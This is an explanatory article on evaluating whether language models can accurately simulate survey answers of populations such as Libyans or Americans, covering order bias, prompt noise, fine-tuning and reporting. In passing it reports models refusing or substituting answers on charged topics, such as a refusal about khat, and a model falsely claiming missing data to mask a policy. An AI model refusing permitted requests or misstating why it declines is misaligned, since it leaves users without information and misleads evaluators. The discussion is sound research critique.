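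The models were worse at matching answers to the people who give them. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in answers a characteristic explains. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but they explained up to 67% in the models' answers. Reduced variety is unlikely to be the cause. Politics makes so little difference among real Americans that the most common answer is probably the same in every political group, so a model that always gave that answer would show no difference between groups. More likely, the models encoded a false link between politics and confidence in banks.

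The typical exaggeration is harder to judge because Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from the full surveys but the models' figures from about 100 respondents per question. In a sample of that size, seven political groups will appear to explain about 6% of the variation even if politics has no effect. The median excess of the models' figures over the human ones on the American questions was between 3 and 10 percentage points, so sample size could account for much of it.

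The same problem affects their finding that models typically widen the gap between the highest and lowest group two- to fourfold. If each person in seven groups of 14 had a 20% chance of agreeing, the highest and lowest groups would differ by nearly 30 points on average through chance alone. The most extreme gaps are too large to explain this way. On whether government or individuals should provide for people, the highest and lowest education groups differed by under 5 points in the survey and by 74 points in Sonnet's answers.

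The larger model in each pair exaggerated more: Sonnet more than Haiku in both surveys, and the larger Llama more than the smaller one. This comparison is safer because all four models answered for the same people. But the larger Llama was also about 7 points more accurate in both surveys, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding that simulation improves with general knowledge. Scale seems to improve a model's estimate of the usual answer more than its estimate of how groups differ.

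An evaluator who looks only for near-identical answers would miss ignorance that a model has filled with stereotypes.

### Recalling an answer or working one out

A correct description can also mislead, because a model may have *recalled* a published figure without being able to *infer* anything else about the group. For example, newspapers widely reported that 62% of Irish voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015. A model that repeats this figure may still lack information about how the vote divided by age, or what Irish people think about a related but less publicized question. If it then role-plays Irish voters badly, the correct description will make the failure look like value enforcement or poor simulation, even though the model lacked the knowledge to role-play them well.

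Testing a model on unpublished data can rule out the possibility that it is recalling the result. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between two completed lives, each told in a few paragraphs covering the person's family, work, hobbies and death. The researchers started from 28 stories and randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. About 2,900 Americans made 29,748 choices, weighted to represent the adult population. Before these results were public, GPT-5.4 chose between the lives in the same pairs, with a prompt telling it that it was an adult American.

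GPT-5.4's choices had a correlation of 0.33 with those of a randomly chosen person, compared with 0.22 between two people. This means the model agreed with a person about 66% of the time, while two people agreed 61% of the time. Agreement is low partly because people are inconsistent. When respondents saw the same pair again four weeks later, only 74% made the same choice. After allowing for this noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model picked the life most people really preferred in 86% of pairs, with a standard error of 12 points.

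The choices also show how much income people would give up for a longer life or an easier job. GPT-5.4 valued longevity 44% more than people did and avoiding hardship at work 32% less, but neither difference was statistically reliable. Letting the model reason first raised its estimated success at picking the majority's preference to 92%, but also made it overvalue longevity by 126%. Scoring the model's choices could therefore give an evaluator a different impression of what it knows than scoring the trade-offs behind them.

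GPT-5.4 couldn't have read the results, so it must have inferred these preferences from other text. That doesn't show that it knows anything specific about Americans. All the respondents were American, and the model might have chosen the same lives with no persona or when answering as a Korean. Asking it to answer as someone from a country with different preferences would test this.

Abdel Haq and colleagues also told the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version added eight answers about attitudes to money, work, risk and long life. Neither version meaningfully improved the results. They point out that much of a model's training text contains little information about who wrote it, so a model may not learn how people's characteristics relate to their preferences. Supplying facts can therefore fail to help a model that does lack knowledge,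 if it also hasn't learned what those facts imply.

Models did worse on another unpublished dataset. In 2010, 52 Koreans in their twenties imagined a weekly shopping trip and chose among three brands of instant noodles. They did this 12 times, each time with a coupon, free gift, prize draw or quantity discount on one brand. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten models these people's profiles and the same offers, and sampled each combination five times. They compared the models with a baseline that ignores the offers and always predicts the pooled human answers.

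| Question | Error of the baseline | Error of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person buys any noodles | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Which brand | 0.074 | 0.014 |
| How many packs | 0.641 | 1.467 |

The first two rows use the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the last uses the Wasserstein distance, so the last row can't be compared with the first two. The first row is nearly uninformative because people bought noodles about 95% of the time, so the four models that bought them every time were hardly wrong.

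The success on brands is harder to interpret because the prompts contained part of the answer. Each prompt stated how the respondent had divided 100 points among the three brands beforehand, for example 50, 30 and 20. The best models must also have predicted how the offers would change people's choices, since the stated preferences were the same under every offer and the baseline already reflects the brands' overall popularity. But that may only require knowing that shoppers generally favour a brand on offer, not knowing about young Koreans in 2010.

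By contrast, the profiles stated how many packs each person bought in a normal week, yet no model beat the baseline at predicting the number of packs, even on the average. The models' answers were generally too concentrated, which looks more like simulation failure than missing knowledge. Moon and colleagues can't confirm this because they didn't ask the models to describe the distribution. Their baseline is also hard to beat, because it comes from the same 52 people, whose behaviour changed only modestly in response to the offers.

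### Option order and labels

Sometimes a model has the right information but answers wrongly because of the question's format. A model that tends to choose whichever answer is labeled A will give the same wrong answers for every group, on both neutral and charged topics. This pattern matches the signs of ignorance described above, so an evaluator has to rule out this bias before concluding that the model lacks knowledge.

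In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey. The US Census Bureau runs this survey to collect facts such as people's sex, income and health insurance. The researchers read each model's next-token probabilities with the answer options in many orders. Every model had a substantial bias related to the letter A, and some kept it when A wasn't the first option.

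Averaging each model's answers over the different orders gave an almost even split on every question for base models. For example, suppose a question has two options and a model puts 80% on A whatever A stands for. It answers 80% No when No is A and 80% Yes when Yes is A, so its average is 50% for each. Randomizing the order removes the bias toward A, but the even split that remains contains no information about the question.

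A model that splits its answers almost evenly can still appear to represent a group whose members disagree, as OLMo did with Mongolia. An even split has a distance of 0 from a group that divides 50 to 50 and 0.40 from a group that divides 90 to 10. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern across three kinds of survey and used it to reinterpret Santurkar and colleagues' result that base models best matched people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Those groups' answers were the closest to an even split in each category. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched badly, had the least even answers.

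Instruction-tuned models' answers were less evenly split, but not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 was closer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions. However, a model has neither a sex nor health insurance, and the prompts didn't name a population for it to describe, so the finding doesn't show that these models would have failed to estimate how many Americans are insured.

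Order effects are less uniform in newer models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), most were small, but changing the order moved GPT-5-mini's answers to yes-or-no questions by as much as 23 points. When Chen and colleagues reversed the options in their surveys, about 10% of Sonnet's answers and 11% of Haiku's changed on American attitudes, as did 14% and 23% on world values. Repeating the American questions unchanged altered only 1% to 3% of answers. When GPT-5.4 chose between life stories without reasoning, its bias towards one position was five times as strong as people's, and in the opposite direction.

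Rating scales have the same weakness. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the scale moved the average answers of Phi-3-mini, a small open model, by about 20% of the scale's length. On a ten-point scale that is about 1.8 points, enough to make a good estimate look like a capability failure.

Telling a model that the order of the options is random, or having it reason first, does little to reduce order bias. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes that neither removes it, and that evaluators who see only a model's text have to vary the order themselves. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) does this for rating scales by keeping the numbers in place and reversing their labels. The evaluator should look at the results for each order before averaging them. A steady 50% under both orders may be a real estimate, but 80% under one order and 20%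 under the other also average to 50%, and show only that the model favors a position.

### Noise from wording and tone

Changes in wording can move answers as well. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models the ten questions that Tao and colleagues had used to place models on their map of national values. They wrote 30 introductions in a neutral, friendly or combative tone, all telling the model to answer as a human being of no particular country. They also repeated one introduction ten times. For each model and question they calculated

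noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. If the ratio is above 1, one model's answers vary more than the average answers of different models do. That happened in 49 of 117 valid combinations of model and question.

Changing only the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to those between countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.1. An evaluator who used a single combative prompt for Mistral could have mistaken an error caused by the prompt for missing knowledge.

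The ratio doesn't show whether a model knows a country. It compares models with each other, so it can exceed 1 just because they all give nearly the same answer. It can also be low when one model's answers are unstable. The question on homosexuality had a fairly low median ratio of 0.57, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its usual answer under 25 of 29 other wordings. Those answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 points on the ten-point scale. Comparing that spread with the error is more useful for diagnosis. An error of one point would be within the range that rewording produces, but an error of six would not.

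Unstable answers may also indicate missing knowledge, since a model that knows little about a group is easily swayed by wording. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) prompted Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine random people's answers. The models' answers to repeated topics were less consistent than resampled survey data. Consistency was a better predictor than language skill of how well a model matched the surveys. Averaging over many wordings helps to separate the two explanations. If the average is close to the survey, the model has some knowledge that individual prompts retrieve unreliably.

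### When the human answers are wrong

Nguyen and Ahmad warn that attitudes may have changed since the surveys behind their map, so even a model that passes every reliability check might not describe any current population well. Combining several years of data creates a similar problem. Chen and colleagues pooled American answers from 2016 to 2024, and their prompt didn't specify a year.

Naming the survey year in the question removes the ambiguity. If an older and a newer survey both exist, the evaluator can also compare the model's estimate with each. If the question is about 2016 but the answer matches the 2024 survey, the model has some knowledge of the group but assigns it to the wrong year.

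Social desirability bias is harder to correct for. A Libyan who accepts homosexuality has good reasons not to say so in a survey. A model that has learned from anonymous posts as well as published polls may estimate more acceptance than the survey recorded and be closer to private opinion. The evaluator would count this as an error, and might even attribute it to value enforcement because the error is in the direction of an accepting default.

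A researcher can ask the model for two estimates, one of what people told interviewers and one of what they would say anonymously. If the first matches the survey, the model had the relevant knowledge and the original question was ambiguous. The second can be compared with surveys that people completed in private, where these exist.

People can also answer sincerely and still act differently. Abdel Haq and colleagues give the example of someone who says relationships matter more than income but takes the better-paid job. The Korean noodle buyers reported what they would buy on an imaginary shopping trip, so a model that predicted real purchases perfectly could still have scored badly.

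### Checks before calling it ignorance

The cheapest checks concern the test itself, so they should come first.

1. Read a sample of the raw replies. Software may have misread a hedged number or discarded most of a small model's answers.
2. Reverse the options and change their labels. If the answer follows a position or a letter, the result says nothing about the group.
3. Repeat the question in several neutral wordings, and compare the spread of the answers with the size of the error.
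4. Check the survey's date, sample and method of interview, and name the year and country in the prompt.
5. Ask for percentages on charged and neutral topics. Compare them with an even split, the average of other groups and the model's default.
6. Ask the same neutral questions about groups with clearly different survey results. Look for answers that are nearly identical and for differences that are much too large.
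7. Include some results that the model can't have read, such as unpublished data or a survey from after its training.
8. Supply background facts that leave out the answer, then supply the answer itself.

Missing knowledge is the best explanation if the errors remain after the first four checks and the model's descriptions are poor on both kinds of topic. This explanation is more convincing if giving the model background facts then improves its answers.

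## What should be done once the cause is known?

A repair also tests the diagnosis, because which errors shrink should depend on the cause. If a developer trains a model on good data about Libya and its descriptions of Libyans don't improve, missing knowledge probably wasn't the cause. After any repair, the evaluator should ask new questions of the same kinds, since the model may have memorized the old ones.

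| Diagnosis | Repair | What should improve |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Facts in the prompt, or training on data about the population | Descriptions, on charged and neutral topics |
| Simulation failure | Ask for the distribution and draw answers from it with ordinary software | Simulated answers on every topic |
| Value enforcement | New preference data or rewards, unless the developer decides to keep the limit | Mainly persona answers on charged topics |

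### Training on survey data

The easiest way to supply missing knowledge is to put real survey results in the prompt, but this can help very little. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) gave four models five similar questions with the real distribution of answers to each. On Pew questions, the models' errors stayed close to the error from assuming an even split among the answers, perhaps partly because of the prompt's format.

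Training worked much better. Suh and colleagues took 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and the answers of 22 groups, such as Democrats and people living in the South. They trained base models to match their next-token probabilities to each group's answers by minimizing

loss = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

where p is the share of the group that chose each option and q is the model's probability. If a group splits 60 to 40, a model that puts 99% on the majority answer has a loss of 1.18, while an even split has a loss of only 0.02. Training of this kind therefore penalizes a model heavily for always giving the most common answer.

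The table shows average Wasserstein distances on questions the models hadn't been trained on. The General Social Survey comes from a different institution, so it is the harder test.

| Predictor | Pew, best prompt | Pew, after training | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
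| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Training cut the error by 32% to 42%. An even split scored 0.178 on the Pew questions, and a random resample of the real respondents scored 0.031, so the trained models were still far from matching people.

The gains extended to groups missing from the training data. Training closed about 47% of the gap between the original Llama-2-7B and the resampled respondents for groups in the training data, and about 45% for age groups left out of it. But a 25-year-old may also be a Democrat from the South, so the age groups weren't entirely new to the model. Predicting Libyans' answers would be a much harder test for a model trained on American surveys.

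The evidence for new countries comes from models trained on the World Values Survey. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports gains on unseen countries and unseen questions. Unseen questions are usually harder, which is a problem for researchers because they often want to simulate a survey when nobody has asked the question yet. According to the subtitle of *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), post-training and survey fine-tuning "erase cross-cultural variance". A developer should therefore check both a trained model's average error and whether it still gives different answers for countries that really differ.

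A trained model should also estimate the full survey more accurately than the sample it was trained on. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, took a small sample of real answers to each of 100 questions and compared several ways of estimating the full survey from it. The sample alone had an average error of 0.135 (on a different scale from the table above). Models without fine-tuning had errors of 0.79 to 0.96, so a researcher with the sample would have done far better to ignore them. Ordinary fine-tuning on the sample gave errors of 0.119 to 0.139, hardly an improvement on the sample alone.

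Huang, Li and Shao's own method reached 0.103 to 0.113. It learns how answers shift when one characteristic changes, such as living in a city instead of the countryside, by combining evidence from many groups. This helps most with small groups, whose own data are noisy, but it assumes that characteristics affect answers independently. They estimate that the method reduces the real data needed for a given accuracy by 53% to 69%.

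These studies don't show how much of the improvement came from new knowledge. Training on answer distributions can teach a model what a group thinks, or teach it to use what it already knew. Suh and colleagues started from base models, so their results can't show whether survey training would remove a block created by post-training.

Changing the prompt's language may also help a model use knowledge it has. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports that prompting in the questionnaire's language aligned models with a country's opinions better than existing steering methods did. But Zahraei and colleagues found that prompting in Arabic made models less accurate and less able to distinguish between Arab countries, so an evaluator should test a change of language for each population.

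### What does a repair with few examples prove?

If a handful of examples fixes a model's answers, the examples probably didn't contain enough information to teach it the population's opinions. For instance, five Libyan answers about work and family don't include Libyans' views on homosexuality. If a model correctly predicts those views after seeing the five answers, it seems to have already known most or all of what it needed.

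Evidence from inside models supports this reasoning. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang estimated the opinions of 22 demographic groups from models' internal activity. Those estimates aligned with people's answers 52% to 66% better than the models' outputs did, an improvement competitive with fine-tuning. Some of what fine-tuning appears to teach may therefore already be in the model. But if the method that reads the activity was trained on survey answers, some of the accuracy may come from that training rather than from the model.

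A repair can also work without drawing on the model's knowledge. In *Beyond Sociodemographic Prompting*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) left the models unchanged and used a regression to correct their answer distributions. This improved alignment with human answers by an average of 16.3% across 15 models and three surveys. As few as five real examples could be enough, although results for some groups got worse.

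Their results on the World Values Survey show why this is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. When the prompt named no group, nine of the 15 main combinations of model and method scored exactly 80.3 out of 100 after correction, although their original scores ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. The regression had probably learned to return much the same distribution whatever the model's estimate was. Those corrections used more than five examples, but a regression can learn a typical distribution from very few.

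An evaluator can test whether the improvement depends on information about Libya by replacing the five Libyan examples with five Danish ones. If the Danish examples improve the Libyan answers just as much, the model has learned a format or a typical spread of answers from the examples. If only the Libyan examples help, the model has used information about Libya, but it may have inferred the new answer from the examples instead of recalling it.

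Training on neutral questions alone would be more informative. Suppose a model learned to reproduce Libyan answers about work and leisure, and its persona answers about homosexuality then became accurate too. The training data could hardly have supplied those answers, so the knowledge was very likely in the model before training. The original errors could still have come from either value enforcement or simulation failure.

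### Drawing answers outside the model

The practical repair for a simulation failure is to have an ordinary program make the random choice instead of the model. The evaluator asks the model for the group's percentages and gives them to the program, which can draw the random numbers that GPT-4o couldn't.

Newer reasoning models still need outside tools to sample randomly. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) drew 1,024 samples each from two Olmo 3 models that reason before answering, and both produced certain values too often. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) proposes a way for models to make less biased random choices without outside tools, but still recommends that sampling normally rely on them.

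Asking for a distribution can also reveal options that don't appear when a model is asked repeatedly for a single answer. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests for a single travel destination produced only two different destinations from Llama-3.3-70B, while one request for a distribution produced 35. A longer list isn't necessarily more accurate, so it still needs checking against real travel data.

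Jang and colleagues, who measured GPT-4o's failures at random choice, recommend descriptions whenever a researcher needs only a population estimate. In their tests of three open models on Pew questions with two to four options, descriptions were more accurate than pooled persona answers every time. For one model, the error was 0.202 with descriptions and 0.362 with pooled persona answers. Sampling from a wrong description only reproduces its errors, and they caution that nobody can verify a description in advance for a population without survey data.

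Drawing the answer to each question separately also loses the connections between a person's answers. If the same half of a population supports two policies, independent draws will give each policy the right level of support, but only 25% of simulated people will support both, instead of 50%. To avoid this, the evaluator can ask for the distribution of answers on the second policy separately for supporters and opponents of the first.

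Some applications need a conversation or an explanation in a person's own words, which a list of percentages can't provide. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest using base models for generated text and post-trained models for direct estimates. A developer could also change post-training. In Jang and colleagues' tests of OLMo-2, the sampling error rose at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.442 in the final one. Jang and colleagues propose scoring groups of answers together instead of one at a time, but they haven't tested this.

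Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, tested a related idea called *Spectrum Tuning*. He collected more than 40 datasets in which a model has to infer from the prompt what range of answers to produce, and post-trained models on them. He reports that this made the models better at following instructions, preserved more variety in their answers, and made them easier to steer towards different judgments.

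### Changing a trained limit

Repairs for value enforcement have less direct evidence behind them. Preference data suit questions that have a best answer. If a developer simply marked condemnation of homosexuality as the better answer for a simulated Libyan, the model might learn to give that answer every time and stop representing Libyans who disagree.

Equal rewards would be a better starting point. In the earlier example, the base model gave condemnation 85% and acceptance 15%, and a reward for acceptance reversed those odds. If both answers receive the same reward when the prompt is clearly a survey simulation, the formula leaves the odds at 85 to 15. This only works if the developer restarts from a model that still has those odds, because applying equal rewards to the finished model would preserve its distorted odds.

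The right fix also depends on which stage of training caused the problem. *Value Drifts* found that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's positions on value questions, so replacing only the preference data could leave the main cause in place. After retraining, the developer should check that persona answers on charged topics have improved while neutral answers have stayed the same, and that the model hasn't become more willing to write abuse outside a survey.

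### Is value enforcement a fault?

The Collective Intelligence Project holds that a model should know enough to represent many cultures' viewpoints and be able to do so when instructed. One of its examples of failure is a model that refuses to explain how people take khat, a leaf chewed socially in Yemen, Ethiopia and Somalia, and instead offers an American drug helpline. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* that models can distort public debate and marginalize communities by misrepresenting or erasing viewpoints.

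A false picture of a population can hurt the minority that the training was meant to protect. Suppose an official deciding a gay Libyan's asylum claim asks a model to simulate public attitudes in Libya. If the simulated Libyans accept gay people, the official may underestimate the danger. A health charity planning a campaign there could make the same mistake.

Some critics, however, object to making models speak as members of a group. Kambhatla and colleagues cite Myra Cheng and other researchers, who warn that such prompts can misportray people and make them seem exotic or alien. Chen and colleagues measured exaggerated group differences, which gives this concern some support. When a developer removes a refusal, the model may produce a caricature instead of the accurate answer the evaluator expected. Even an accurate simulation could be harmful if someone uses it to mass-produce hostile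 posts in Libyan voices.

The Collective Intelligence Project replies to the second concern by describing pluralism as "competency, not license". It accepts that ethical limits and safety still matter, and leaves developers and users to decide what a particular product should do. The critics' concern about caricature is harder to answer, because competence at imitation has to be demonstrated separately for each group.

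Engelmann and Movva (2025), in *LLMs’ Pluralistic Compatibility*, argue that anyone who wants a pluralistic model should explain why pluralism matters for their application. A pollster needs answers in their real proportions, while someone preparing for a debate needs to understand every serious position, including rare ones. A model can be accurate about a population and still leave out many minority views. In a gun control example from Poole-Dayan and colleagues, people held six distinct viewpoints. A response that covered one held by 61% of participants and another held by 5% would represent about two-thirds of the people but only a third of the viewpoints.

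### What a model can represent and what it may say

The Collective Intelligence Project distinguishes between capability and policy. A developer can apply this distinction by testing what a model can do without its usual restrictions, then deciding which of those abilities to offer to the public. A developer that claims a refusal is deliberate should be able to show that the unrestricted model can answer accurately.

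One compromise is to let the model describe a population's views but limit its answers in persona on charged topics. The model could estimate that 85% of Libyans consider homosexuality never justifiable, without writing a condemnation in the voice of a Libyan. Kambhatla and colleagues suggest that asking for a distribution may reduce caricature, since it can include people who disagree. Researchers could still use their own software to draw simulated answers from the percentages, so they would lose little for ordinary multiple-choice surveys, but they would lose realistic interviews and discussions. A wrong percentage could also look more authoritative than it should.

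This compromise doesn't justify substituted answers, because a refusal at least prompts the user to look for the survey elsewhere. A refusal should also give the real reason. If a model claims to have no data on Libya when its developer has restricted the topic, it misleads the user and the evaluator by presenting a policy as missing knowledge.

Published aims can leave these choices open. Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote Meta's goal for its 2025 model Llama 4 to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". That goal supports explaining the arguments for a view, but it doesn't settle whether the model should estimate how many Libyans hold the view or answer as one of them. The phrase "both sides" also fits poorly when a question has six viewpoints. A clearer policy would cover estimates, arguments and persona answers separately, and state how the model should decline each.

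### What an evaluation should publish

Evaluators should publish the errors for both persona answers and descriptions, because the two often favour different options, as Liu and colleagues found. A reader who sees only the description score could choose the model for simulated interviews and get very different results.

Several kinds of accuracy matter even within persona answers. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, tested four models on European attitudes to AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted individual respondents best, but some other models came closer to the real spread of certain answers. Some models also ranked age and education groups correctly by level of support but got the levels themselves wrong. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues therefore recommend checking the property that the intended use requires rather than relying on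 a single overall score.

Studies should report refusals in their results even when the main analysis has to exclude them. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* excluded questions that at least one model refused completely, such as the one about sexual harassment claims. The study discloses this exclusion, which keeps the comparison between models fair but removes some of the questions where value enforcement is most likely.

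Here is what a report on the invented Model A might contain. It uses the errors given earlier, and the other details are also invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Charged topics | Persona error 0.45, description error 0.12, even split 0.31 |
| Neutral topics | Persona error 0.20, description error 0.10, even split 0.30 |
| Double difference | 0.23, with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.32 |
| Refusals | 12% of charged persona requests and 2% of neutral ones, counted as an extra answer option |
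| Questions | 29 charged and 47 neutral, with their wording and how the evaluator matched them |
| Model | Exact version, test dates, full prompts, language, temperature and number of runs |
| Human data | Survey, year, country, sample size and the error of a resample |
| Likely cause | Value enforcement, with moderate confidence; about 0.10 of the charged error looks like ordinary simulation loss |
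| Other explanations | People may rarely write about these topics in the first person; no base model was available |

The last two rows matter because the errors alone don't show the cause. The version matters because a developer can change the model's post-training without renaming the product, and the diagnosis may then no longer apply.

If an evaluator publishes every partner question, developers could train on them. The Collective Intelligence Project plans to keep some of its scenarios and scoring rubrics private for this reason. An evaluator could publish most of the questions so that others can check the matching, and keep a comparable set private to test whether a later repair worked.
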